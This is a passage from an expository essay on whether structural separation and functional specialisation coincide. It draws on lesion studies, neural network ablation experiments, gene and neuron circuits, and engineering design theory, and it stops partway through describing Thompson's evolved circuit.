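Martha Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, challenged what she called the locality assumption, the idea that undamaged components carry on as before. If components constantly exchange signals, damage to one changes the input to the others, and a patient's behaviour reflects the state the whole system settles into without the missing part. In 1966, James Sprague reported that removing the visual cortex on one side of a cat's brain made the cat ignore objects in the opposite half of its visual field. Destroying the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, on the other side of the brain made the cat respond to them again. The second lesion improved performance, which also contradicts premise 5.

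Young, Hilgetag and Scannell took the criticism further in 2000 by simulating lesions in a model of the connections between the thalamus and the cortex. They found that all the usual ways of inferring function from lesions, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures. In *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain* (2009), Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues likewise describe the effects of a lesion as depending sensitively, and often unpredictably, on its location.

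In other counterexamples, there may be no distinct components to find. Davies repeats one of Shallice's, in which two patients have blind spots in different places. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other sees at 15 but not at 9. This is a perfect double dissociation, but the cells for the two positions belong to one continuous map.

The best-known counterexample is David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), which used an artificial network that reads words aloud by way of their meanings. As Bullinaria describes it, the network had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, and it learned 40 words. Layers of "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning and sound units, and pulled an almost correct pattern towards the correct one. Cutting connections from the letters to the next layer mainly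 impaired the reading of abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired the reading of concrete words.

Plaut had given concrete words more features of meaning than abstract words. A concrete word could therefore lose part of its input and still leave enough of a pattern for the clean-up units to repair. Abstract words, with few features, relied more on the direct connections. This made concrete words more robust to damage near the letters, but more vulnerable when the clean-up units were cut off. Every word used both pathways, so the network had no separate parts for concrete and abstract words. A researcher who knew only about the two impairments could easily have inferred that there were two separate word stores.

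Even the same kind of damage in the same place can have opposite effects in different copies of a network. Malharin and colleagues trained ten copies of a simpler network, with 51 letter units connected directly to 113 units for features of meaning, on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words. They then made ten copies of each trained network and damaged these 100 copies by randomly removing between 10% and 80% of the connections in one set. Damage to the connections from letters to meaning usually affected abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. When damage to the connections among the meaning units affected one type of word disproportionately, it was always concrete words.

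Malharin and colleagues count one patient with each of the two opposite patterns of impairment as a double dissociation. This standard is lenient, because when random damage produces a spread of results, some patients are likely to show each pattern by chance. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) make the same point about their own single-mechanism network, and describe its apparent double dissociations as the tails of a bell curve. Their explanation also applies to clinical research, since patients with extreme patterns are the most likely to become famous.

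### The defenders' replies

Bullinaria regards the dispute over Plaut's network as largely about terminology. In his view, the two damaged places contribute to different degrees to the two kinds of words, and the only disagreement is whether to call them modules. His reply works if a double dissociation is meant to show only that two parts contribute differently. It doesn't support the stronger conclusion that each kind of word is handled by its own part of the network, which many people wanted the method to establish.

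Another reply is that many artificial counterexamples arise because the networks are small. Shallice wrote in 1988 that nobody had yet produced a strong double dissociation with two lesions in a properly distributed network, where no single unit matters much. Bullinaria and Nick Chater tested this by damaging networks that had learned both regular items, which followed a consistent rule, and irregular items, which did not. In small networks, losing a few connections could ruin performance on almost any item, so dissociations appeared in both directions. In larger networks, damage no longer produced dissociations that spared the irregular items. The regular items, which the networks had learned first and most securely, were the last to be lost.

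Bullinaria shows the effect of size by comparing networks with 30 and 100 hidden units, the units between input and output. In the smaller network, many single connections contributed more to an output unit than the sum of all its inputs, because the other inputs largely cancelled out. Very few connections did so in the larger network. Plaut's hidden and clean-up layers had only ten units each, but the different demands of the two kinds of words are enough to explain his average result without appealing to chance.

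Bullinaria reports that damage spread throughout a fully distributed network, even a large one, can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones. This happened when irregular items appeared 20 times as often as regular ones in training, so their frequency could make up for their irregularity.

Defenders also point out that the method can succeed without locating anything in the brain. *From Action to Cognition* argues that lesion studies have mainly identified the components of mental abilities, and that many researchers took little interest in where the damage was. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) maintain that data from damaged systems can constrain theories even when the theories are networks with blurred boundaries, and offer models of two parts of the spelling process as examples. Chater rejects double dissociation as a general principle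 for discovering mental structure, but agrees that particular impairments can count against particular theories. For instance, some patients can read real words but not invented ones, and this single dissociation challenges some network models of reading.

The counterexamples do not undermine this more modest use of the evidence. A theory that specifies a system's components and how they interact predicts the effects of damage, and observations of patients can contradict those predictions. Without such a theory, a double dissociation is weak evidence about what the components are.

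### Lesions in a microprocessor

*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic lesions to a simple electrical system and concludes that double dissociations typically fail to reveal a system's modules. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied a much wider range of neuroscientists' methods to a simulation of a much more complicated device, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and other early home computers. Engineers understand this chip completely, including its division into registers that store numbers, a decoder that interprets instructions and a unit that does arithmetic.

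The chip's "behaviours" were three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording found that a few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the five they gave as examples had no direct connection with brightness. Differences between stages of the game probably produced the pattern. They also summarised the activity of all the transistors as six underlying signals and compared these with 25 known signals in the chip. Some matched the clock, and one matched the switch between reading and writing memory. Like a successful probe, these matches showed that the information was present but explained little about how the chip processes it.

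For the lesions, they forced each of the 3,510 transistors permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) Jonas and Kording call it grossly misleading to treat the 186 transistors that stopped only one game as specialists, perhaps "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors", though that is the usual reasoning. The transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that carry out whatever operations a program uses. A transistor can matter to just one of the three games because only that game needs a particular operation before its first frame. They doubted that the results would carry over to other games.

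These lesions avoid most of the problems of studying brain-injured patients, because every simulated chip was identical, the damage was exact, and no tissue healed or reorganised. A transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needs and another that only *Space Invaders* needs form a perfect double dissociation, and the two games do depend on different parts. But it is a mistake to treat the games as the chip's functions, because they don't match the jobs that engineers divided the chip into. As with the village shops, the conclusion depends on which functions are listed.

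The chip is an imperfect comparison for a brain because disabling one transistor stopped all three games in 44% of cases, whereas brains and large networks often tolerate the loss of a single unit. Jonas and Kording accept that removing something larger, such as the entire graphics chip, might separate functions roughly. In their view, understanding a function requires knowing both where it is located and how the part's outputs depend on its inputs, which engineers know for every module on the processor.

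Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from lesions if they had controlled exactly which code the processor was running, for example by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. Researchers who ablate parts of language models have similar control because they choose every input. But they still have to decide which operations to test, and Jonas and Kording note that a researcher could search for an adder only if they already knew that processors have adders.

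## Why neither property guarantees the other

A system that averages the outputs of two identical networks for recognising handwritten digits has structural separation without functional specialisation. No connection runs between the two networks, so they are completely separate, with a Q of 0.5 (the maximum for two groups) and an n-cut of zero. But they do the same job, so switching one off halves the score for every digit without changing which digit scores highest for any image.

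With a different list of functions, the village shops could count as specialists, but the copies still couldn't, because the network relies on both of them equally for everything it can do.

Specialisation doesn't guarantee separation either. The busy restaurant kitchen had specialised cooks without separation, and a computer is a more extreme case, because its functions can be separable without having any parts of their own. Suppose that one processor takes turns running a chess program and a spelling checker. We can delete the chess program and the spelling checker will work as before. But both programs use the same registers and the same adder, and a broken adder would probably ruin both. At most, one program might need an operation that the other never uses, as some of the games did on Jonas and Kording's simulated chip. (The instructions for the two programs do occupy different places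 in memory, so the example concerns the processor and not the whole computer.)

These cases refute both inferences as general rules. But nobody trained the copies to divide up their work, and engineers designed the processor to be shared, so the inferences might still be reliable for systems that learn or evolve.

### Two digits and one bit

Béna and Goodman tested whether separated modules would learn to specialise on a task that seems suited to specialisation. Each of their networks has two recurrent modules. Every unit connects to every unit in its own module, and a fraction *p* of the possible connections between the modules exist in each direction. In the main experiment, each module has 25 units and receives an image of one handwritten digit. Each module also has its own output layer, and the network's answer comes from the module with the single strongest output.

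The correct answer depends on parity. If both digits are odd or both are even, the network must report one of them, and otherwise it must report the other. (The published formula and the worked example disagree about which digit goes with which case. This doesn't affect the results, because Béna and Goodman trained the networks to give both the digit that the rule selects and the one it rejects.) The modules can divide the work, because each needs only to recognise its own digit and send the other module one bit, for "odd" or "even". Sending the full identity of one of ten digits would take about 3.3 bits.

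Q has a simple formula for these networks. A module of *n* units has *n*² internal connections, counting one from each unit to itself, and sends *pn*² connections to the other module. The total for the network is 2*n*² + 2*pn*², so the fraction inside modules is 1/(1 + *p*). Each module has half of all the connection ends, so chance would put 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2 of the connections inside modules. Therefore:

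*Q* = 1/(1 + *p*) − 1/2 = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*))

For modules of 25 units, this gives:

| Fraction *p* | Connections in each direction | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 312 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | about 62 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 0.498 |

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation by probing, ablation and correlation. For probing, they tested whether a probe could identify a digit from a single module's activity. For ablation, they trained a readout to identify the digits from both modules together, then masked one module to see which digit the readout got wrong. In the correlation test, if a module's activity hardly changes when only one digit changes, the module mostly reflects the other digit.

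They rescaled each measure so that chance counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. A module's score is its value for one digit minus its value for the other, and the specialisation of the whole network is half the difference between the scores of its two modules:

*F* = |*F*₀ − *F*₁| / 2

Suppose a probe's accuracy is 91% for a module's own digit and 19% for the other digit. Chance is 10%, so the rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.1, and the module's score is 0.8. If the other module is its mirror image, with a score of −0.8, then *F* is 0.8. If a probe is equally accurate for both digits from either module, *F* is 0.

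On all three measures, specialisation was weak even in networks with a Q above 0.4, and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. With *p* = 0.1, there are about 60 connections in each direction for a message that needs only one bit. Nothing in the training discouraged a module from receiving much more about the other digit than its parity. The networks also became more accurate as *p* increased, so the extra connections were useful. (Béna and Goodman's 2021 preprint used modules of 100 units and a different set of measures, so its numbers are not comparable.)

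### When the modules specialised

Béna and Goodman then varied the networks' resources, inputs and outputs. When each module received only its own digit, specialisation depended most on the number of connections between the modules, because a module could get information about the other digit only through them. When both modules received both digits, specialisation was much lower and depended mainly on the size of the modules. The modules specialised when they were too small for either to recognise both digits by itself.

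When Béna and Goodman made the two digits match more often, one digit helped predict the other, and a strong enough correlation prevented specialisation. Specialisation was higher when they replaced the digits with letters and gave each module a different set, probably because learning to recognise one set helped less with the other.

A bottleneck of five units between the modules and the output layer also increased specialisation, perhaps because it left more of the computation to the modules. So did a shared output layer. With separate outputs, one module often ended up determining all the decisions, which required information about both digits.

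Specialisation could also change from one moment to the next in a single trained network. Béna and Goodman tracked it in networks whose modules had separate inputs and a shared output layer. When the images stayed the same and the modules had many connections between them, specialisation fell sharply as soon as communication began, then levelled off. When the images were noisy, so that every time step brought new information, specialisation kept falling.

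In another test, the two digits emerged from the noise at random times. If only one digit was visible, both modules came to specialise in it. Once both were visible, each module first specialised in its own digit. This specialisation then faded, and it faded faster in networks with more connections. Neither the connections nor Q changed during a run, so no score based on wiring alone could have tracked these changes in specialisation.

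### Objections to the experiment

Q may be the wrong measure of structural separation, a limitation that Béna and Goodman accept. They did not systematically try alternatives. The n-cut would not have helped, because for two equal modules it is 1 − 2*Q*. Both scores change little across the differences that matter here. Reducing the connections in each direction from 62 to one raises Q only from 0.41 to 0.50, so the sharp rise in specialisation near the maximum is partly an effect of the scale. Béna and Goodman found the relationship clearer when they plotted specialisation against the logarithm of *p*. A measure of the information that passes between the modules might predict specialisation better still, but one cannot calculate it from a wiring diagram, so the practical warning still applies to anyone who has only the diagram.

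Another objection is that the task is too simple. Béna and Goodman reply that a simple setting let them vary one factor at a time, and that if a fixed notion of specialisation fails here, it is unlikely to work for more complex systems. They also acknowledge the opposite argument, that the network may have been too simple for specialisation to emerge. They used only two modules and one training method. One simple network is enough to refute the claim that separation always brings specialisation, but it is weak evidence of how often the two occur together in brains or large networks.

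The third objection is the most damaging to the main result. If one module makes all the decisions and the other supplies it with context, they have different jobs. Béna and Goodman agree that this is arguably a form of specialisation and that their measures miss it. All three measures test which digit a module's activity reflects, not what the module contributes to choosing between the digits. The main experiment also used separate outputs, where this division of labour tends to appear. It therefore shows that separated modules need not specialise by digit, but it does not show that they had no division of labour.

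### One set of genes, several behaviours

In the early embryo of the fruit fly *Drosophila*, the four genes *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* and *giant* are active in broad bands between head and tail. These bands help determine where the body segments will form. Towards the front, the boundaries of the bands stay in place, but towards the rear they drift forwards. The genes regulate one another, mostly by repression, through so many links that the network has no structural clusters.

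Verd, Monk and Jaeger (2019), in *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*, looked for modules in the network's behaviour instead. They took a mathematical model that fitted measured protein levels, removed each gene in turn, and checked at each position along the embryo whether the remaining genes behaved as before. In each of three regions, one gene was dispensable.

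| Region (% of body length from the head end) | Dispensable gene | Remaining genes | Boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–47 | *knirps* | *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *giant* | Fixed |
| 49–59 | *giant* | *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* | Fixed up to 52%, moving beyond it |
| 61–75 | *hunchback* | *Krüppel*, *knirps*, *giant* | Moving |

In every region, the three remaining genes form the same type of circuit, an AC/DC circuit. *A spectrum of modularity in multi‐functional gene circuits* (Jiménez, Cotterell and colleagues, 2017) describes it as two simpler circuits laid over each other. One is a switch, in which genes A and B repress each other, so whichever gets ahead stays on and keeps the other off. The other is a ring, where A represses B, B represses C and C represses A. The ring can oscillate because A, while on, keeps B off, which allows C to come on and turn A off. Both circuits include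 A's repression of B. The strengths of the links determine whether the whole circuit behaves like a switch or an oscillator, much as an electric current can be direct (DC) or alternating (AC).

*Krüppel* belongs to all three circuits in the embryo, and each of the other genes belongs to two. The circuits' functions can still change separately, even when two of them depend on the same link between the same two genes. The front and middle circuits both include *Krüppel*'s repression of *hunchback*. When Verd and colleagues strengthened this link in the model, the fixed boundaries in the middle circuit began to move, but the front circuit still behaved as a switch. To change the front circuit, they also had to strengthen *hunchback*'s repression of *giant*. This could explain why moving boundaries extend much further forward, to about 40% of body length, in the scuttle fly *Megaselia abdita*.

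The evidence comes from a model, and the three-gene circuits reproduce that model's behaviour only approximately. Beyond 63% of body length, the rear circuit fails to move one boundary of the *giant* band, and Verd and colleagues suspect a fourth circuit is involved there. The conclusion also depends on what we count as a part. Every nucleus in the embryo contains all four genes, and the model omits protein movement between nuclei. In a graph whose nodes are genes, the functions overlap, but if we count the proteins in each nucleus as separate nodes, the regions are disconnected from one another and each has its own behaviour.

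Some circuits can't be divided even into overlapping modules. Jiménez and colleagues simulated a row of 33 cells containing identical two-gene circuits and tried all 1,200 possible wirings, with ten million settings for each. They found 584 wirings that could spread an active state from cell to cell and 632 that could make active and inactive cells alternate. They then studied circuits that could switch between these two behaviours in response to an outside signal and needed both genes for each. Some were hybrids of two simpler circuits, like the AC/DC circuit. Others, which they called emergent, had wiring that they could not separate into one circuit for each behaviour. The emergent circuits were just as robust as the hybrids, so there is no reason to expect selection against them for being fragile.

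We also cannot infer a circuit's function from its wiring. *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* covers nearly 17 million simulated three-gene circuits, which have 104 wiring patterns among them. Each pattern could perform at least 12 functions, depending on how the genes combined the signals they received. Jaeger and Monk say that structure constrains what a network does but does not determine it.

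### One set of neurons, two rhythms

In the nerves that control a crab's stomach, the same cells can serve two functions in the same place at the same time, whereas the fly's genes do different jobs in different places and the processor runs its programs at different times. According to *When complex neuronal structures may not matter*, the stomatogastric ganglion of the crab *Cancer borealis* has only 26 or 27 neurons, of fourteen identified types. *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission* describes two circuits in this ganglion. The gastric mill circuit controls chewing, and the pyloric circuit controls the pumping and filtering of chewed food.

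The two circuits have easily distinguished rhythms. *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* gives a period of about one second for the pyloric rhythm, which runs continuously. The gastric mill rhythm has a period of 6 to 10 seconds and starts when neurons outside the ganglion trigger it. The functions are therefore largely separable, since pumping continues without chewing. But two types of neuron, IC and VD, fire in time with both rhythms, so not every neuron can be assigned to a single circuit.

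Some neurons also change circuits. *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* describes a neuron, LPG, that at first fired only with the pyloric rhythm. When the experimenters applied a neuropeptide (a small signalling molecule), LPG began to fire with the chewing rhythm as well. The pyloric rhythm then sped up and slowed down at different phases of the chewing rhythm, and both changes required LPG. The peptide alters how the neurons behave without adding connections between them, so a wiring diagram alone could not have shown which rhythms LPG would join.

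### Two ways of grouping units by function

Asking whether structure matches function assumes that parts can be grouped by function in only one correct way. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) tested this assumption on 249 networks that recognised handwritten digits. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 units. Units in the same layer have no connections to one another, so counting direct connections could not group them. Lange and colleagues instead drew a graph in which the weight of each edge was the functional similarity of the two units it joined, then looked for the division with the highest Q.

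They defined similarity in four ways. Two definitions are "upstream", meaning they concern how inputs affect the units. Under these, two units are similar if their activities vary together across images, or if they are sensitive to changes in the same pixels. The other two are "downstream" and concern how the units affect the output. Under these, two units are similar if changing them affects the same outputs, or if the effect of one on the network's error depends on the activity of the other. Each definition had a raw and a normalised version, making eight measures.

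Units can easily fall into different groups depending on whether they are sorted by what they detect (upstream) or by how they affect the output (downstream). Suppose one unit responds to a closed loop in the top half of an image and raises the score for the digit 8. A second unit responds to the same loop but raises the score for 9. A third responds to a loop in the bottom half and raises the score for 8. Upstream grouping puts the first unit with the second, while downstream grouping puts it with the third.

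Lange and colleagues found that the upstream measures usually agreed with each other about which units belonged together, and so did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between upstream and downstream. They had expected all eight measures to give similar results. Training only slightly reduced the gap between upstream and downstream measures. The downstream measures also agreed with each other in untrained networks, so their agreement is not evidence that the networks had learned a division of labour.

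A high Q was not good evidence of this either. Dropout raised Q dramatically by making the units within each group behave almost like copies of one another, while the number of groups changed little. Lange and colleagues say that this similarity has little to do with what people normally mean by a module. They suggest that it may also explain why Filan and colleagues found dropout networks easier to cut into clusters.

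These results come from a preprint about digit recognition, a task that may have no natural division into parts. In the peer-reviewed version, which covers more classification tasks, Lange and colleagues report the same disagreement between upstream and downstream groupings. Both versions group single units, so they could miss functions carried by directions spread over many units. Anyone who says that a network's structure matches its functional modules still has to specify whether they mean units that respond to the same things or units that have the same effects.

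### The missing premises

For a system with two parts and two jobs, A and B, a valid argument from separation to specialisation could run as follows:

1. The system does both A and B.
2. Its two parts exchange very little information.
3. With so little exchange, the parts cannot divide a single job between them.
4. Neither part can do both jobs.
5. Therefore, one part does A and the other does B.

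A wiring score such as Q is evidence only for premise 2, and Béna and Goodman's networks show how weak that evidence can be when each connection can carry several bits. Two identical copies satisfy premise 2 perfectly but violate premise 4. So do two modules that each receive both digits and are large enough to recognise them. To support premise 4, an investigator would need to know what information each part receives and how much the part can do with it.

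The reverse argument, from specialisation to separation, needs different premises:

1. One part does A and the other does B.
2. Each job needs many connections within its own part.
3. Neither job needs much from the other part.
4. The system has few connections that its jobs do not need.
5. Therefore, the parts have many connections inside them and few between them.

The restaurant kitchen violates premise 3. Vision may violate it too, since Lange and colleagues point out that knowing what an object is helps to locate it, and vice versa. A network that starts with every possible connection between its layers will violate premise 4 unless something removes or weakens the unneeded ones. Premise 1 can also fail if the only evidence for it is that A and B are separable functions, because the same parts may do both jobs, either in turn, as the processor does, or at once, as the IC and VD neurons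 do.

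## Modularity in engineered systems

Engineers can design a product to have both structural separation and functional specialisation, so they do not have to infer one from the other. Ulrich (1995), in *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm*, calls a product modular if each function has exactly one component of its own and the interfaces between components are "de-coupled". Two components are coupled if changing one requires changing the other for the product to work properly. A product that lacks either property is "integral". The Open Group's *Product Architecture*, part of a technical standard, still takes its definition of product architecture from Ulrich.

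Decoupling is a kind of structural separation, but unlike Q, which depends on the connections in the finished system, it depends on whether changing one component requires changing another. An expansion card may have dozens of connections to a computer, yet the owner can replace it without changing anything else. Almost any two neighbouring components are coupled to some extent, since making one run 1,000 °C hotter would probably mean redesigning the other. Ulrich therefore considers only changes that would be useful.

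### Two trailers

Ulrich illustrates the definition with a cargo trailer that has six functions. In the modular version, a box protects the cargo from the weather, a bed supports its weight, a hitch connects the trailer to the car, a fairing reduces air drag, springs suspend the structure and wheels transfer the load to the road.

The integral version consists mainly of an upper and a lower shell with slots cut in them. The strip of material between two slots acts as a spring, so the shells are also the suspension. The cargo hangs by straps from the upper springs, and the axle is attached to the lower spring. A nose piece contains the hitch, helps carry the load, and affects drag through its shape.

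A trailer with one component per function may still not meet the other half of the definition. Suppose the box grips the edge of the bed in a slot exactly as wide as the bed is thick. Making the bed thicker to carry heavier cargo then requires a new box.

The difference matters to a manufacturer who wants to offer a choice. With two types of hitch, an optional fairing, and three types each of box, bed and springs, there are 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 possible trailers. The modular design needs 13 types of component to make them all (Ulrich says 12, but his list adds up to 13). The integral design needs 73, including 12 types of nose piece, one for each combination of hitch, drag and load rating. Ulrich points out that computer-controlled machines that can cut each shell to order would remove much of this disadvantage.

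Whether functions and components match one to one depends on how finely we divide them. If every screw counts as a component, no trailer has a one-to-one match. To solve this, Ulrich imagines the product in its smallest pieces and asks whether any way of grouping them gives one group per function. The answer also depends on the list of functions, as it did with the village shops. Either trailer has a one-to-one match if its only listed function is "expand cargo capacity".

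### Suh's independence axiom

Nam Suh, a mechanical engineer at MIT, developed a theory called axiomatic design in the 1970s by looking for what good designs had in common. Its first axiom is to keep a product's functions independent. A designer lists the functional requirements, which are what the product must do, and the design parameters, which are the physical variables that the designer can set. Each entry of a "design matrix" is the effect of one parameter on one requirement while the other parameters stay fixed:

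*A*ᵢⱼ = ∂FRᵢ/∂DPⱼ

The usual teaching example is a tap that must control both the flow and the temperature of water. Suppose that the hot supply is at 60 °C and the cold at 10 °C, and that each currently provides 3 litres a minute, making 6 litres a minute at 35 °C. A basin with two taps and a mixer with a single lever respond differently to small adjustments:

| | Hot tap: 1 more litre a minute | Cold tap: 1 more litre a minute | Lever: lift for 1 more litre a minute | Lever: turn to replace a tenth of the flow with hot water |
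|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in flow (litres a minute) | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Change in temperature (°C) | +3.6 | −3.6 | 0 | +5 |

The two taps have a full matrix, and Suh calls such a design coupled. To get warmer water at the same flow, a user has to open the hot tap further and partly close the cold one, usually in several small corrections. The lever's matrix is diagonal because each movement changes only the temperature or only the flow, so Suh calls this design uncoupled.

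A triangular matrix is in between. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Axiomatic Design*, a set of lecture slides, gives this one for a freezer compartment:

| | Fan | Compressor | Condenser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even temperature | X | 0 | 0 |
| Correct temperature | X | X | 0 |
| Correct humidity | X | 0 | X |

The fan affects all three requirements, but a designer who sets it first can then set the compressor and condenser separately. Suh calls such a design "decoupled", though Ulrich uses the word differently. According to Van Eikema Hommes (2010), a design satisfies the axiom if its matrix is diagonal or triangular.

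The matrix describes functions and gives little information about physical separation. A lever mixer may contain the same two valves as a pair of taps. Lifting the lever opens both valves, and turning it opens one while closing the other. Each function belongs to a combination of valve movements rather than to a single valve, just as each task in the two-unit network described earlier had its own direction although neither unit was specialised. Hong and Park (2011) note that modules found with Suh's method leave out the physical relationships between components, so they add a second matrix to record them.

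A design matrix that is diagonal on paper may also turn out not to be diagonal in use. Foley, Puik and Cochran (2017), in *The Faucet Reloaded*, report measurements from a lever tap in Iceland, where the hot water arrives at about twice the pressure of the cold. With the lever at its middle temperature setting, the water was 30.5 °C at low flow and 41.0 °C at full flow. Starting the dishwasher raised the water temperature from 37 °C to nearly 51 °C. A thermostatic mixer kept the average temperature between 44.4 and 44.8 °C at every flow, but it needed an extra mechanism.

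Foley and colleagues also question the list of functions. Most people washing their hands want warm water and only a minimum flow. If that flow is a constraint rather than a function, the only function left is to provide warm water, which two separate taps can do. Suh (1996), in *Introduction to Axiomatic Design*, makes a similar point about an upright refrigerator door. The door is a good design if its only purpose is to give access to the food, but a poor one if it must also save energy, because cold air escapes whenever someone opens it.

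### Parnas and information hiding

Programmers had used modules for years before David Parnas asked how they should choose them. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing an indexing program into modules. The program reads lines of text, forms every circular shift of each line by moving words from the front to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. From "cats chase mice" it would also produce "chase mice cats" and "mice cats chase", so a reader could look up the line under any of its words.

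The conventional version follows a flowchart, with one module for each step (reading the lines, shifting, alphabetising and printing) and another to run them in order. The alternative version has a further module that stores the lines. Other modules call it to get, say, the third character of the second word in line five, and do not depend on how the lines are stored. Parnas called this principle information hiding. Each module hides one design decision from all the others, and its interface reveals as little as possible about how the module works.

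He then considered five decisions that a programmer might want to change later.

| Change | Modules affected in the flowchart version | Modules affected with information hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different input format | Input | Input |
| Stop keeping every line in memory | All | Line storage |
| Pack the characters differently | All | Line storage |
| Store the shifts in full instead of as an index | Shifter, alphabetiser, output | Shifter |
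| Alphabetise gradually instead of all at once | Alphabetiser, output | Alphabetiser |

Each module in the flowchart version is a separate piece of code with one easily named job, but the modules are coupled because they all rely on the same arrangement of data in memory. Parnas notes that control passes between modules much more often in the information-hiding version, so a graph of calls between modules could easily make the flowchart version look better separated. Such a graph would omit shared assumptions, which are the connections that matter for later changes.

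Parnas points out that the two versions could even be identical once a computer has translated them into machine instructions. He also recommended inserting short routines directly into the code that uses them, to avoid the overhead of so many calls, and accepted that the boundaries between modules might then be unclear in the final code. For him, a module was a responsibility given to a programmer, and good modules made the program easier to write, change and understand. A trained neural network has no such source text for an investigator to consult.

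Parnas argued for information hiding but did not test it in an experiment. A good programmer could write the whole index in a week or two, and he called it a subjective judgement that the information-hiding version was easier to understand. He also acknowledged that his design needlessly specified the order in which the shifter delivered the shifts, which ruled out producing them in alphabetical order from the start. Ulrich cites a later study by Korson and Vaishnavi that found strong evidence that modular programs are easier to change.

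Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, names two ways in which a program's modules can fail to match its functions (Jackson 2026, *modularity in software*). "Conflation" means that one module serves several functions, so programmers cannot write or reuse the code for one without the others. "Fragmentation" means that one function is spread over several modules, so changing it means changing all of them. A blogging program with a single module for users may conflate logging in, following people and receiving notifications. Commenting is fragmented if adding a comment takes code in the modules for articles, comments and users.

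In a design matrix, a parameter that affects several functions appears as a column with several entries, and a function that depends on several parameters appears as a row with several entries. The two taps and the integral trailer have both faults.

Jackson warns that removing dependencies can make a program harder to read. Programmers sometimes add intermediate modules so that, for example, the code for posts never refers directly to the code for comments. This reduces coupling, but a reader has to work through more code to find out what happens to the comments when a post is deleted. Jackson prefers to state the link openly, as a rule that deleting a post deletes its comments.

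### Why designers pay for modularity

Designers have limited time and memory, and a well-chosen interface lets them ignore most of the product while they work on one part. It also lets them divide the labour. Ulrich describes how separate teams or outside suppliers can design and test the components of a modular product in parallel, then assemble the product and look for unexpected interactions. The designers of an integral product have to consult each other constantly and test components together, and late changes tend to spread to many parts. Ulrich cites evidence that the car makers with the shortest development times specified what a component had to do and how it connected to the rest, and left the details to others.

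Modules also make reuse and repair easier. Sony kept the same tape mechanism through many models of the Walkman and changed the case around it. A driver can replace a worn tyre without touching the suspension. The tyre has a highly integral design, but the driver only needs to get the right size.

In *Design Rules* (2000), Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark added an economic reason for modularity, which is that it lets designers keep successful experiments and discard failures. Suppose a company redesigns two parts of a product, and each new part is equally likely to make the product one point better or worse. If the parts are independent, the company can keep only the improvements, and it gains one point on average. If it must accept or reject both parts together, it gains two points when both succeed, which happens a quarter of the time, and nothing otherwise, for an average of half a point.

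### What modularity costs

Giving each function its own component often requires extra material. An ordinary motorcycle has a steel frame as well as an engine and transmission. In some high-performance motorcycles, the metal casing of the engine and transmission is strong enough to serve as the frame, which saves weight but gives one component two functions. Packing parts closely saves space but couples them. In a modern car, the wheel, brake and suspension fit so tightly under the bodywork that a small change to the wheel cover can require a substantially different brake disc.

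Ulrich argues that modular design suits qualities that depend on one part of the product, such as the brightness of a tail light, because specialists can perfect that part separately. Qualities that depend on nearly every part, such as weight, noise or fuel efficiency, can only be optimised with an integral design. Low cost can also depend on nearly every part. Material is a large share of the price of a disposable pen or razor, which favours integral designs that users throw away instead of repairing.

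Standard components may be larger or more powerful than a particular product needs. Modular organisations can also find it hard to rethink the product as a whole, since each group knows only its own component. Ulrich therefore rejects the idea, which he attributes to Suh, that a modular architecture is always best. They disagree partly over definitions, because one physical part can have several design parameters. A motorcycle casing could satisfy Suh's axiom if its designers could adjust its strength without disturbing the gears inside, but it would still be integral by Ulrich's definition.

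### A circuit that nobody designed

Most of these benefits go to the people who design, build or maintain a product. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex presented a circuit that no human had designed. His paper *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes its task, which was to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The circuit occupied a square of 100 cells on a chip whose cells and connections can be reconfigured by software. It had no clock or external timing components. A signal passes through a cell in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts about a ten-thousandth of a second, and many people thought the task impossible.

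Thompson began with 50 random configurations, each a string of 1,800 bits. He loaded each one onto the real chip, fed it both tones, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages. The best configuration passed unchanged into the next generation. The program produced the other 49 by recombining parents, with a preference for high scorers, and flipping a few bits at random. The best of the first generation gave a constant 5 volts for both tones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit switched between the two voltages with no visible errors.

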